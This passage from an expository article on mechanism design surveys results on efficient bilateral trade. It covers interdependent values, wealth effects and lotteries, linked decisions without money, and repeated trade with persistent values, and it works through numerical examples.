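| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 16% | −0.050 |

If γ is positive, a partner who buys the other out learns that the other's signal was lower, which is bad news about the asset. A partner who sells learns that the other's signal was higher, so the share was worth more than the seller had thought. If γ is negative, good news for one partner is bad news for the other, so the gains are larger and dissolution is easier than with private values.

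According to Kunimoto and Zhang's *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (2020), Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (2003) found that Cramton and colleagues' positive result for equal partners does not carry over to interdependent values. Fieseler and colleagues also proved that when single crossing holds and types are independent, an ordinary mechanism can achieve efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade only if a fixed price would do so.

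### Two dimensions of information

Most sellers know more than one relevant thing. In another of Mezzetti's examples, a landowner knows both the quantity of oil in the land, q (between 1 and 2), and their own extraction cost, c (between 0 and 2). The land is worth 2q − c to the owner and q to a potential buyer, who knows neither number. The owner should therefore sell when c exceeds q.

Again, the mechanism can only offer the owner some amount T for giving up the land, and the owner will accept if T is more than 2q − c.

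| Quantity q | Cost c | Value to owner | Value to buyer | Efficient decision | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Sell | T of at least 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Keep | T of at most 1.3 |

No T meets both requirements, because one more unit of oil offsets two more units of cost for the owner but only one in the efficient decision. A single payment can make the owner's choice depend on 2q − c, when it should depend on q − c.

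Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that this conflict is the normal case. In their main theorem, each party's information has one component for each possible decision. Let aₖ be the amount by which a small increase in component k raises the party's own value for decision k, and let Aₖ be the amount by which it raises the total value to everyone. For any two decisions k and l that are both possible given what the party knows, an efficient and Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism requires

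aₖ/aₗ = Aₖ/Aₗ.

For some types, k and l are equally good for the group. The party must be indifferent between k and l for each of these types, or the mechanism would make the wrong choice for similar types. But given the payments, the types for which the party is indifferent lie on a different curve unless the two ratios are equal. The ratios are equal when values are private, and when each component affects everybody's value by the same amount. Otherwise they are equal only by coincidence, for a set of parameters with zero volume.

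The theorem allows unlimited subsidies and compulsory participation, but it assumes that signals are independent. When signals are correlated, bets like those Crémer and McLean described may help. When signals are one-dimensional, the equation relaxes to an inequality: if a party's signal raises its own value more under k than under l, it must also raise the total value more under k. Many sets of parameters satisfy this inequality, and the resulting payments do not depend on how the signals are distributed.

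Even an arbitrarily small amount of interdependence rules out full efficiency, but the loss can also be small. In the landowner example, suppose q and c are independent and uniform. The best rule sets T at 4/3 and captures 8/9 of the possible gains from trade. A buyer who paid that price would lose 1/9 on average, so even this rule requires a subsidy or compulsory participation.

That rule is easy to find because there are only two decisions, so the single number 2q − c describes everything the owner cares about. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain that a single number is generally not enough when a party cares about three or more outcomes, as in an auction of several different objects or one in which bidders care who else wins.

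The theorem concerns Bayesian honesty, which means that telling the truth is each party's best choice on average over the others' possible signals. In 2006, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame proved a stronger result for mechanisms in which honesty must remain each party's best choice even after it learns the others' signals. For almost all interdependent valuations with multidimensional signals, a rule without lotteries can meet this requirement only if it makes the same decision whatever the parties report, so even inefficient rules fail if their decisions depend on the reports.

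### Payments that wait for the results

These impossibility results apply when payments depend only on what the parties report before the decision. But a buyer who drills for oil will eventually find out how much there is. In *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2004) showed that efficiency is possible if the parties observe their value from the decision before making their final payments.

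In the landowner example, the owner first reports q and c, and the mechanism decides who gets the land. If the buyer gets it, the buyer later reports what it turned out to be worth. The owner receives that amount, and the buyer pays the q that the owner reported. The buyer's payment does not depend on the buyer's own report, so the buyer has no reason to lie. The owner therefore ends up with 2q − c by keeping the land or the true q by giving it up, and cannot gain by misreporting. If both are honest, the budget balances and neither loses by taking part.

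This method works as long as the buyer's realised value equals q on average. It also works for the car, where the buyer pays 1.5 times the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's realised value. Every seller is then willing to sell.

The person reporting the realised value has no reason to be honest, since the report affects only the other party's payment. Some values also take too long to observe. Kunimoto and Zhang's example is a work of art whose value to its owner depends on how other people appreciate it. They compare the two-stage mechanism to a tenure-track job, in which a university observes an academic's work before settling the terms of a permanent contract.

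Mezzetti's general mechanism is always efficient, and its budget balances when everyone is honest, but participation may not be voluntary. Kunimoto and Zhang show that the mechanism never satisfies voluntary participation in the variant of the uniform example, even when the seller's and buyer's γ differ. If both are 1/2, it misses the participation requirement by 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the best ordinary payments. Under Mezzetti's payments, each party's payoff also reflects how its signal affects the other's value, so payoffs differ more across types.

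Kunimoto and Zhang's mechanism uses fines instead. If the parties trade, the buyer pays the full value implied by the two reported signals. Otherwise, nobody pays at this stage. Whoever ends up with the good then reports what it was worth. If this report disagrees with the earlier ones, the other party pays a fine.

If γ = 1/2 on both sides, a buyer with a signal of 0.8 who reports 0.6 saves 0.2 whenever the seller's signal is below 0.6, which is worth 0.12 on average. The other 40% of the time there is no trade, and the seller finds that the good is worth 0.1 more than the reports implied. Fining the buyer more than 0.3 when this happens makes the lie unprofitable. A seller who overstates their signal and then trades is also fined, once the buyer discovers the good's true value. Trade is efficient, the budget balances if both are honest, and participation is voluntary, although the seller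 receives the whole gain. An ordinary mechanism would need a subsidy of 1/4.

When the buyer's γ is larger than the seller's, buyers with the highest signals always trade, so a seller facing them never keeps the good and cannot detect a false report. What these buyers pay therefore cannot depend on their own report. If the seller's γ is 1/3 and the buyer's is 1/2, this applies to buyers with signals above 3/4. A buyer with a signal of 0.9 gets the good free from a seller with a signal of 0, but pays 1.75 to a seller with a signal of 1 for a good worth 1.4. This buyer gains on average but would want to withdraw in the second case. In Kunimoto and Zhang's calculations, the mechanism always works if the buyer's γ is at most 0.77. It fails for some higher values, such as 4/5 for the buyer and 1/2 for the seller, because some sellers would refuse to take part.

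The fines also require the parties to observe the good's value very precisely. If γ is 0.001 for both parties, the buyer's lie changes the seller's value by only 0.0002, and the seller must notice this for the mechanism to work. Any random variation in the good's value would expose honest parties to fines. The mechanism's success with slight interdependence therefore gives little reason to expect that real traders could use it to get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

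Kunimoto and Zhang report that Galavotti, Muto and Oyama found a condition under which a similar two-stage mechanism, also using fines, dissolves a partnership efficiently for any ownership shares and leaves no partner worse off ex post. In the uniform variant with two parties, the condition holds only if both have the same γ.

When the same parties make decisions repeatedly, they can observe the results of one decision before settling the payments for it in the next period. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) uses this to construct an efficient mechanism whose budget balances in every period if everyone is honest. The theorem doesn't cover whether the parties would take part voluntarily.

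### Many informed traders

Interdependence matters less when no party knows much that the others do not. Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite call a party informationally small if adding its information to everyone else's would hardly change the conclusion. Suppose 100 companies have each surveyed the same land, and the best estimate of how much oil it holds is the average of their results. A company that overstates its result by 20% raises the estimate by only about 0.2%, so it has little to gain by lying.

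If the surveys are correlated, a small reward for agreeing with the others can outweigh this gain. Once the estimate is announced, each company needs to report only its own costs. Values are then private, so VCG payments work again. But the seller of a used car may be the only person who knows its quality, which would make the seller as informationally large as possible.

Andreyanov and Sadzik (2021), in *Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange*, design mechanisms that do not require knowing how signals are distributed. Their traders have one-dimensional signals and exchange a single divisible asset. In one example, some traders value the asset partly according to the average signal of others in their group. An ordinary double auction can stay inefficient in this market no matter how large it is, because traders cannot tell from a high price alone whether others in their group have good news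 or traders outside it want to buy.

Andreyanov and Sadzik let traders make their offers conditional on how much each of the others trades. Each trader pays a VCG-style price plus a tax proportional to the square of the quantity traded. The tax always covers the deficit that VCG payments would produce, but it makes everyone trade slightly less. Honest participation leaves no trader worse off ex post.

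The largest gap between any trader's allocation and the efficient one is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of traders, plus a bound on the average effect of one trader's signal on the others' values. No mechanism that meets the same constraints can make this gap shrink faster. The result requires that no trader is large enough to move the market, that each signal's influence fades as the market grows, and that everyone trades the same asset. The last condition excludes used-car markets in which each seller knows about a different car.

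## Money, wealth and limits on payment

Every payment rule described so far assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that a party's utility is the value it puts on the decision plus its money. Groves payments make a party care about the others' values by giving it their value in cash, so they rely on money being worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. The AGV mechanism and the bets on correlated types require that parties care only about their average payments. All of these rules also assume that parties can pay whatever the formula requires.

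Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes quasilinear utility too. Without it, efficient trade can become easier or harder.

### Trading chances instead of goods

Suppose a seller has a good and $20, and a buyer has $80. Each party's utility is the logarithm of its money, plus log 4 if it has the good, so getting the good is worth as much as quadrupling one's money. The seller will not sell for less than $60, and the buyer will not pay more than $60, so an outright sale benefits neither of them.

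But they both gain if the buyer pays $30 and they toss a coin for the good. Each then has $50 and an even chance of the good, which is worth as much to them as $100 without it. Before the deal, each was as well off as with $80 and no good. The seller has little money, so $20 is enough to compensate it for accepting an even chance of keeping the good instead of keeping it for certain. The buyer has more money and would pay up to $40 for an even chance of getting it. With quasilinear utility, the two amounts would be equal.

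Garratt and Pycia build on this extra gain in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. They call an outcome efficient if no other division of the money and of the chances of getting the good would make one party better off without hurting the other. This standard differs from giving the good to whoever values it most, because what someone will pay here depends on how much money they have.

Let c be the utility that the seller gets from the good and v the utility that the buyer gets from it, in place of log 4. When a lottery is efficient, the seller must end up with the share v/(c + v) of the combined money, whoever wins the good. The seller could therefore get more money by understating c. To prevent this, the mechanism lowers the seller's chance of keeping the good when it reports a lower c. If types are independent, this chance must rise with the reported c at the rate

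(1/c) × E[1/(c + v)], averaged over the buyer's types.

A seller who slightly raises their report loses utility from money at the rate E[1/(c + v)] and gains utility from the good at c times that rate. The two effects cancel when the report is honest.

Suppose c and v are independent and uniform between 1 and 1.8. In an outright sale, the seller's lowest acceptable price would lie between $34 and $101 and the buyer's highest between $51 and $67, so a sale would benefit both parties for some pairs of types but not others. Under the lottery, the buyer pays between $16 and $44 and has a 28% to 72% chance of getting the good, depending on the reports. Every type gains from taking part, with the worst-off seller gaining the equivalent of about 4% more money and the worst-off buyer about 5%.

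Garratt and Pycia use the same form of utility in an example with types between 2 and 100. A seller of type 51 who reports truthfully keeps the good 50.5% of the time and has an expected payoff of 24.87. If the seller reports 2 instead, it receives more money but keeps the good only 43.3% of the time, and its expected payoff falls to 22.01. Every type gains at least 0.79 by taking part. But the seller starts with less than one part in 10²² of the combined money, so almost any payment makes it far better off. The example proves that trade can be efficient even when types vary widely, but it offers little evidence about ordinary sales.

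Garratt and Pycia's general theorem requires the parties to be at least slightly risk-averse and willing to pay more for the good when they are richer. Private information must also affect the marginal utility of the good proportionally more than that of money. Efficient trade is then possible without a subsidy for every initial division of the money except possibly one, provided that utility depends little enough on private information. Sometimes a fixed price is enough, or the seller is rich enough that keeping the good is already efficient. The scope for efficient trade shrinks as preferences approach the quasilinear case. In the 2023 version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia report that efficient trade is compatible with substantial private information at empirically grounded levels of risk aversion.

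For some preferences, efficient trade is possible whatever effect private information has on utility. Suppose having the good multiplies the utility of money by 1 + c for the seller and 1 + v for the buyer. Without reporting anything, the parties can put the good and all their money into one lottery, with each party's chance of winning equal to its share of the money. If the seller has $20 and the buyer has $80, the seller wins everything with probability 20%. The seller's expected utility is 0.2 × 100 × (1 + c), the same as before, and the buyer's rises from 80 to 80 × (1 + v).

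Such lotteries never require anyone to pay more than they own, whereas the bets on correlated types can. But the loser may pay and get nothing, so both parties must commit to the result before the draw. The designer must also know how each type's utility depends on money. And when efficiency requires a lottery in which both parties keep some money, honest reporting is almost never best for both parties once each knows the other's type.

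### When a party cannot pay

Limits on payment can leave a good with the wrong owner even without private information. Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.9 but has only 0.4 to spend, and the seller values it at 0.5. Under Groves payments the buyer would have to pay 0.5, so they cannot trade even if an outsider covers the usual deficit. A lottery recovers part of the gain from trade. If the buyer pays 0.4 for an 80% chance of getting the good, the seller breaks even on average and the buyer gains 0.32 on average, out of a possible 0.4.

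The buy–sell clause for partnerships can hurt a partner who is short of cash. Suppose two equal partners value the whole asset at 0.8 and 0.5, and the first has only 0.1 to spend. If the second partner knows this, they can name a price of 0.25 for the whole asset. The first partner cannot afford the 0.125 it would cost to buy the other half, so they must sell their own half, which is worth 0.4 to them, for 0.125. A partner with enough money can never lose by choosing between buying and selling, but this one loses 0.275, and the asset goes to the partner who values it less.

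A loan can solve the problem if the lender accepts the good as security. This doesn't work for mechanisms that also charge parties who get nothing. Under the AGV payments with the 1/4 fee, for example, a buyer who values the good at 0.4 and meets a seller at 0.5 owes about 0.2 and has no good to pledge. If a mechanism makes allowances for poor parties, richer ones can claim to be poor. Garratt and Pycia suggest that a designer can often verify how much money someone has, but not how much they value the good.

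### Bargaining without money

If the parties cannot pay each other, a mechanism can achieve much less. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule without lotteries can produce at least three outcomes, and the parties may rank these in any order, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only under a dictatorship, where one party gets its favourite outcome whatever the others report. In *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014) obtained a related dictatorship result for the exchange of goods. It applies to efficient rules that make honesty a dominant strategy and meet two further conditions on how they respond to reports.

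When there are only two outcomes, people can vote honestly, but their votes don't show how much they care. Suppose two departments in a company disagree about an issue. Winning is worth 3 to a department if its stake is high and 1 if it is low. Each is equally likely, and the departments' stakes are independent. The department with the higher stake should win, which would yield 2.5 on average. But if the departments only have to report their stakes, both will say "high", and the company can do no better than toss a coin, which yields 2 on average.

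The departments can do better if they settle several such issues together. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) require each party's reports to match the frequencies expected from the distribution of its types. Here, each department must mark exactly half of the issues as high. If only one department marks an issue high, that department wins it, and a coin toss settles the rest.

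Marking an issue high now raises a department's chance of winning it by one half, whatever the other department does. If the other marked it low, the chance rises from 1/2 to 1, and if the other marked it high, from 0 to 1/2. Using the high marks on the issues that matter most to the department is therefore a dominant strategy. With two issues and stakes of 3 and 1, for example, a department always does best to mark the first one high.

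Some misreports remain, because a department with high stakes on three issues out of four still has to mark one of them low. The share of forced misreports shrinks as the number of issues grows.

| Issues settled together | Average value per issue | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coin toss) | 2.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.31 | 63% |
| 10 | 2.38 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.46 | 92% |

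Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, for a general class of decisions, the loss caused by private information becomes negligible in this way if the parties face enough independent copies of the same problem. They also show that every equilibrium approaches the intended payoffs. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the share of false reports still goes to zero and the theorem still holds.

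The rule depends on the designer knowing how often stakes are high. If stakes are high only 20% of the time but each department must mark half of the issues high, it has to give many unimportant issues the same mark as the important ones. Even with a very large number of issues, the departments then get only about 63% of the possible improvement.

Linking also helps a buyer and a seller who can use money. Suppose they negotiate over many goods at once and must accept or reject a single contract for all of them. Their valuations are independent and distributed as in the uniform example. Under the AGV payments with the 1/4 fee, about 41% of buyers would refuse a contract for one good once they knew their valuation. Only about 3% would refuse a contract for ten goods, because few buyers have low valuations for most of the goods, and almost nobody would refuse one for a hundred. *A note on linked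 bargaining* describes a more refined linking mechanism that approaches efficiency exponentially fast as the number of goods grows and eliminates unwanted trades in the limit.

### When stakes persist

Quotas work because a party that cares little about one issue probably cares more about another. If a department's stakes are all high or all low, it gains nothing by choosing where to put its marks, and the rule does no better than deciding by coin toss.

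The same problem arises when decisions come one after another. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, study a designer who can supply one unit of a perishable good in each period. The recipient always wants the unit, but supplying it is worth the cost only when the recipient's value for it is high. A hospital faces a similar choice when patients call a nurse, since they appreciate attention even when they don't urgently need it. If patients could pay, a price between the low and the high value would solve the problem. Without payments, the designer can reward a recipient for forgoing a unit now only by supplying more units later.

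Persistence makes this reward less valuable. Suppose a unit is worth 1 or 3, with equal probability in the long run. If values are independent over time, a recipient who gives up a unit worth 1 today can expect the next period's unit to be worth 2 on average. If each value lasts into the next period with probability 0.9, that average is only 1.2. Guo and Hörner show that efficiency falls as values become more persistent, although the recipient may benefit.

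In the best mechanism, the recipient has a budget of units it may claim without justifying them. Claiming a unit reduces the budget by one, and forgoing a unit can raise or lower it. Allocation is efficient at first, but after a random length of time the recipient gets either every later unit or none. Efficiency declines over time because the designer can keep its earlier promises only by ignoring the recipient's needs in later decisions.

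In simpler schemes, two parties exchange favours, keep track of who has done more, and refuse further favours when the balance becomes too uneven. Guo and Hörner report that such schemes are nearly efficient if the parties are patient enough and the rules are well calibrated. They also cite calculations by Hauser and Hopenhayn in which giving every favour the same weight, regardless of history, can reduce the surplus by up to 30%.

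### What can serve as money

Quasilinear utility is a reasonable approximation for a large firm buying something that costs a small part of its wealth. Figueroa and Skreta note that money plays a central role in mergers, acquisitions and labour contracts. The approximation is less suitable for a firm close to bankruptcy, which may be unable to pay and may gamble with money that its creditors stand to lose. If a department can't keep what it saves from its budget, its managers value cash less than staff, equipment or priority in a queue.

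States can pay each other through aid or debt relief, but voters may object to selling some rights at any price, so governments often trade concessions instead. A trade concession can replace money in a dispute over fishing rights if both sides know what it is worth to each of them, can adjust its size, and expect it to be carried out. If a tariff cut costs one country $1 for every $0.80 the other gains, a fifth of the payment is wasted.

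When the value of the concession is private, each side has a reason to exaggerate what it is giving up. Quotas on how many claims each side can call high priority can limit the exaggeration if the issues are similarly important, the stakes vary independently across issues, and both sides are bound to the whole package. Quotas help little when one issue outweighs all the others. A government that cares a hundred times more about a border than about anything else on the agenda will call the border a high priority, but its neighbour may do the same, and no concessions on fishing can compensate the loser.

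## Repeated trade

In a one-off sale, a buyer who values the good at 0 will refuse any charge. A buyer who deals with the same seller every month may value this delivery at 0 but the next at 0.9. If refusing today's charge ends the relationship, this buyer will pay up to the value of the trades they still expect. Gains from future trades can therefore cover information rents that the gains from a single trade cannot.

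### When the future covers the deficit

Suppose the seller in the uniform example can supply a new, perishable good each period, and both parties draw new values each time. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a gain of 1 next period, allowing for the risk that the relationship ends before then. If a party discounts next period's gains by 10% and the relationship has an 80% chance of continuing, δ is 0.72.

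Let the parties use Groves payments every period, so that each receives the whole gain from trade, and charge each of them a fee of 1/12. The two fees cover the average deficit of 1/6. A buyer at 0 gets nothing this period and pays 1/12. In every later period it expects 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, which is worth

(1/12) × δ/(1 − δ)

today. The buyer stays if this is at least 1/12, which means that δ is at least 1/2. The same calculation applies to a seller at 1.

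If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.383, the seller receives 0.817 and an outsider contributes 0.433. If the values are 0.4 and 0.5, there is no trade and the outsider collects 0.167.

Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, proved that the threshold is 1/2 for any distributions of the buyer's and seller's values that cover the same range. In their version, each party does best by being honest whatever the other's current value, and neither wants to leave even after learning it. Below 1/2, no payments can make trade efficient under these conditions and balance the budget on average.

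The scheme depends on trade stopping for good if a trader refuses the fee. But after a refusal, both traders would gain by resuming trade, and a trader who expects this has less reason to pay. Athey and Miller assume the traders can commit not to renegotiate.

### Who carries the imbalances

The outsider breaks even on average, but its surpluses and deficits accumulate like a random walk, so the running total eventually exceeds any fixed limit. In the uniform example, the total after 100 periods is typically about 2.4 away from zero, or 14 times the average gain from trade per period.

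The parties can do without the outsider if honesty only has to be best on average. With fresh values each period, they can repeat the expected-externality payments with the 1/4 fee, which always balance. The worst-off types expect to lose 1/12 today and gain 1/12 in each later period, so the threshold for δ is again 1/2. If the parties can also quit after seeing the result, they must be more patient. Under the equal-division version, an honest party can lose up to 1/4 in one period, and its expected future gains are worth that much once δ reaches 3/4. Those gains then replace the deposit of 1/4 that kept the parties to a one-off contract.

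Athey and Miller impose a stricter condition, that honesty must be best for each trader whatever the other's current value, because a trader might delay its report or spy on the other. They show that if the budget must also balance in every case, efficiency fails by at least a fixed amount, however patient the traders are. Promises of better terms later do not help, because as long as future trade is efficient, one party's gain from such a promise is the other's loss. The promise therefore works just like a balanced payment today, and Groves payments cannot balance in every case, as the earlier example with two buyers and two sellers showed.

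The traders could instead threaten to trade less efficiently in the future, but this wastes gains from trade. In Athey and Miller's numerical calculations, it often does no better than repeating the best posted price, and otherwise only slightly better. In the uniform example, the traders can do no better than a posted price of 1/2 every period, which captures 75% of the gains.

Efficient trade is much easier to achieve if a bank can carry limited imbalances. In Athey and Miller's model, the traders have an interest-free joint account. They can borrow up to the value of their collateral and deposit up to a fixed limit, and the bank breaks even on average. When the balance is low, the payments always add to it, and when it is high, they always draw on it. Trade can be efficient in both situations. In the uniform example, payments based on a reference price of 1/2 never cost the organiser anything,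 while plain Groves payments never leave it a surplus. But a trader's report affects the balance, which affects the trader's later payments, so the immediate payments have to offset this effect. Athey and Miller find that this works in the uniform example if δ is at least 0.93, but for some distributions it does not work at all.

Another of their schemes works for more distributions but gives up some trades. When the balance is near its lower limit, the traders trade inefficiently in a way that never reduces it. Near the upper limit, they skip trade and withdraw money, and in between they trade efficiently. In the uniform example, the scheme captures 90.1% of the gains when δ is 0.67 and 98.9% when it is 0.95. However, the traders could collude against the bank by agreeing to make the largest possible withdrawal every period.

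### Values that persist

A customer who needs a part badly this month will probably need it next month too, so the value it reports today also helps predict its later values. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended VCG to such settings in 2010 with the dynamic pivot mechanism. Each party's contribution is the total value that everyone can expect from now on, minus what the others could expect without that party. In each period, the mechanism sets payments so that a party's gain equals its contribution from that period on, minus the discounted contribution it can expect from the next period on.

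Suppose a buyer can try a machine for one period and then use it for one more. The trial is worth 0.2 to the buyer and reveals whether using the machine in the second period will be worth 1 (with probability 1/4) or 0. The seller values each period's use at 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the pair loses 0.1 during the trial and gains an expected 0.175 afterwards, so the trial is efficient. The buyer's contribution is 0.075 in total and 0.175 in the second period, so it must lose 0.1 during the trial. It therefore pays 0.3 for a trial worth 0.2. If the machine proves useful, the buyer pays another 0.3 for the second period. Otherwise, it leaves and owes nothing more.

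When today's trade has no effect on later values, these payments reduce to ordinary Groves payments repeated every period. They give traders an incentive to report truthfully even when their values persist over time, because a trader's earlier reports do not affect its later payments. The mechanism still runs a deficit.

### Balancing the budget when reports reveal the future

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, showed how to balance the budget in such settings when the parties' types are independent of one another. Repeating the static expected-externality formula is not enough, as a small example shows.

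Suppose a seller reports its cost one period before the buyer learns its value, and the cost stays the same. The cost and the value are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When the seller reports r, the buyer's expected value from efficient trade is (1 − r²)/2, so the naive formula pays the seller that amount. In the next period, the buyer's report imposes a cost of r on the seller if they trade, so the formula charges the buyer r. The budget balances if the two parties make these payments between themselves.

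In the static mechanism, a party's report could not affect the payments that the formula made for the other party's report. Here the seller collects the buyer's charge, which averages r(1 − r). A seller with cost c therefore chooses r to maximise

(1 − r²)/2 − c(1 − r) + r(1 − r),

which gives r = (1 + c)/3. A seller with no cost claims a cost of 1/3, and one with a cost of 0.8 claims only 0.6.

Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism pays each party the change that its latest report makes in the others' expected payoffs. Before the buyer reports, the seller's expected cost is r(1 − r). If they trade, the buyer's report raises this cost to r, so the buyer pays the difference, r². If they do not trade, the cost falls to zero, so the buyer receives r(1 − r). With r = 0.4, for example, the buyer pays 0.16 or receives 0.24. These payments average zero whatever the seller reports, so the seller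 can no longer profit from them, and its best report is r = c.

In a longer relationship, the change also covers the others' expected gains in all later periods. The payments for a party's own reports depend on how those reports change expectations, and the payments it makes for the others' reports average zero as long as the others are honest.

Balancing the budget does not ensure that the parties will participate voluntarily. Athey and Segal show that the mechanism can be self-enforcing if the parties are patient enough and their types follow an ergodic Markov chain with finitely many states. In such a chain, the next type depends only on the current one, and the influence of the starting type eventually fades.

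Endre Csóka has raised a different objection, that efficient play in the balanced team mechanism can be eliminated as weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Honesty is an equilibrium of the mechanism, so no other strategy beats it while everyone else is honest. But another strategy may do equally well in that case and better when someone else is dishonest, and a cautious party would then prefer it. A party that is sure its partners are honest still has no reason to lie, but the existence of an honest equilibrium becomes weaker evidence of how people will play.

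### How much persistence efficient trade can survive

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, found the exact condition for efficient trade when values persist. Let Y be the discounted gains from efficient trade over the whole relationship. Efficiency is possible if and only if

lowest E[Y | buyer's initial information] + lowest E[Y | seller's initial information] ≥ E[Y].

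This condition applies the static theory's test for fixed fees to the whole relationship. The left side is the most the parties would pay at the start for the right to trade with Groves payments, and the right side is the deficit those payments create. If the condition fails, the shortfall is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. Hiding the parties' reports from each other does not relax the condition.

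When it holds, the parties can trade efficiently with a balanced budget in every period if they commit at the start. They can instead keep the right to leave at any time if a third party commits to covering temporary deficits. Having both a balanced budget and the right to leave in every period requires more than this condition, and is impossible if everyone knows when the last trade will be, because that trade is then a one-off sale.

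To see the effect of persistence, suppose that each party keeps its current value from one period to the next unless a random event, with probability ρ, replaces it with a fresh draw. A buyer who starts at 0 gains nothing until its value changes, after which it can expect the average gain. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that if both parties' values have the same range, the condition becomes

√(ρ_B ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,

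where ρ_B and ρ_S are the buyer's and the seller's probabilities of a change. When δ is 0.9, values have to change with probability 11% per period on average, in the sense of this formula. If the buyer's changes with probability only 4%, the seller's must change with probability 31%. If either party's value never changes, the other's cannot make up for it. And if both change with probability 5%, efficient trade in the uniform example needs a subsidy that averages 0.063 per period, compared with 0.167 for a one-off trade.

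### Private knowledge of how values evolve

A party may also know more about its own future than the other party does. A supplier may know that its costs will usually be high even if they are low this month. In one of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, each party draws a new value between 0 and 1 each period and privately knows whether its distribution leans towards high or low values. To an outsider, all values between 0 and 1 look equally likely.

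| Range of possible long-run averages | Lowest discount factor for efficient trade |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (known to both) | 0.50 |
| 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | None below 1 |

In the last row, a buyer whose values average 1/3 and a seller whose costs average 2/3 each expect a gain of only 1/12 in each later period, half the usual amount. Together they would pay at most 1/6 per later period and nothing for the current one, which is never quite enough. This holds however rare these extreme types are, as long as they are possible and the overall distribution stays the same. Likewise, if the parties privately know how persistent their values are, efficiency is as hard to achieve as if both were known to have the most persistent values possible.

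This sensitivity to extreme types can make the practical loss look larger than it is. If values follow a normal distribution, they have no lower or upper limit, so some buyers start with values so low that they expect almost nothing from the relationship. Full efficiency then always requires a subsidy equal to the entire expected gains. But Skrzypacz and Toikka show that very patient traders can get close to efficiency without a subsidy if they refuse to deal with anyone who starts at an extreme value and trade efficiently otherwise.

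When some loss is unavoidable, its timing depends on what the parties know at the start. In Skrzypacz and Toikka's model with normally distributed shocks, the best rule allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by some margin. If the parties initially know only their current values, the margin shrinks towards zero as that information goes out of date. If they instead know their long-run averages and values are persistent, the margin grows over time.

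### Trading more often

When traders' values are persistent, more frequent trade differs from greater patience. Economists often treat the two as equivalent because both bring the discount factor δ closer to 1, but more frequent trade also leaves less time for values to change between periods.

Suppose each party's value changes once every 20 years on average, and both parties discount the future at 10% a year. A buyer whose value is 0 waits about 20 years for its first gain, whether the parties can trade monthly or hourly. With almost continuous trade, this buyer expects a third of the average discounted gains, as does a seller whose value is 1, so together they can pay only two thirds of the deficit. Skrzypacz and Toikka find that trading ever more often leads to efficiency only if the geometric mean of the rates at which the two parties' values change is at least the discount rate. Here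 that mean is 5% a year, below the 10% discount rate. If the parties discounted at 5% or less, almost continuous trade could be efficient.

### With and without an intermediary

A third party that commits to a contract for the whole relationship may later expect to lose money on it. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) considers an intermediary that can leave whenever this happens, and traders who can leave in any period. If each trader's report becomes public at the end of the period, and honest reporting only has to be best on average, efficient trade is possible with such an intermediary in exactly the same cases as with a balanced budget and no intermediary.

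With fresh values each period, the threshold for δ is 1/2 in all these arrangements. When values persist, the right to leave greatly affects the threshold. The table applies the conditions to the uniform example, assuming both parties' values change with the same probability.

| Discount factor | Lowest probability of a change: third party committed throughout | Lowest probability of a change: no third party, or one that can leave |
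|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% |

The condition in the last column is hardest to meet after a trade between a buyer at 1 and a seller at 0. Large gains are likely to follow, so Groves payments would create large deficits. But if the buyer's value has just dropped to 0, the buyer will leave rather than pay a high fee. Lamba finds the same pattern in an example with two possible types on each side.

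Lamba's mechanism charges each trader a fee every period, based on the other trader's last report, and then applies Groves payments adjusted for discrete types. In an example with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the buyer values the good at 1 or 0.05 and the seller at 0.95 or 0. If values are independent over time, the fee is about 0.23. Collecting everything at the start would require a payment 14 to 20 times the highest periodic fee, which many traders could not afford.

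Without an intermediary, the payments between the traders can also be large. If each value persists with probability 0.9, then in a version that shares the gains equally, the buyer sometimes pays 1.61 for a good it values at 1, and the seller sometimes pays the buyer 0.88 although they do not trade.

An intermediary helps if traders might learn each other's current values before reporting, because its mechanism can make honest reporting best in every case under the same conditions as before. Athey and Miller found that a balanced budget rules this out. An intermediary also helps if the traders never see each other's reports. When each observes only its own payment and whether they traded, a balanced budget allows just one price for trade at any point in the relationship. In Lamba's example, no single price suits both a buyer whose value is 0.05 and a seller whose value is 0.95, although each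 should sometimes trade.

### Traders who can hide their arrival

All these results assume that the relationship has a known beginning, when both parties must accept the contract or lose the future gains. Daniel Garrett showed that the deficit seen in one-off trade reappears if traders arrive at random.

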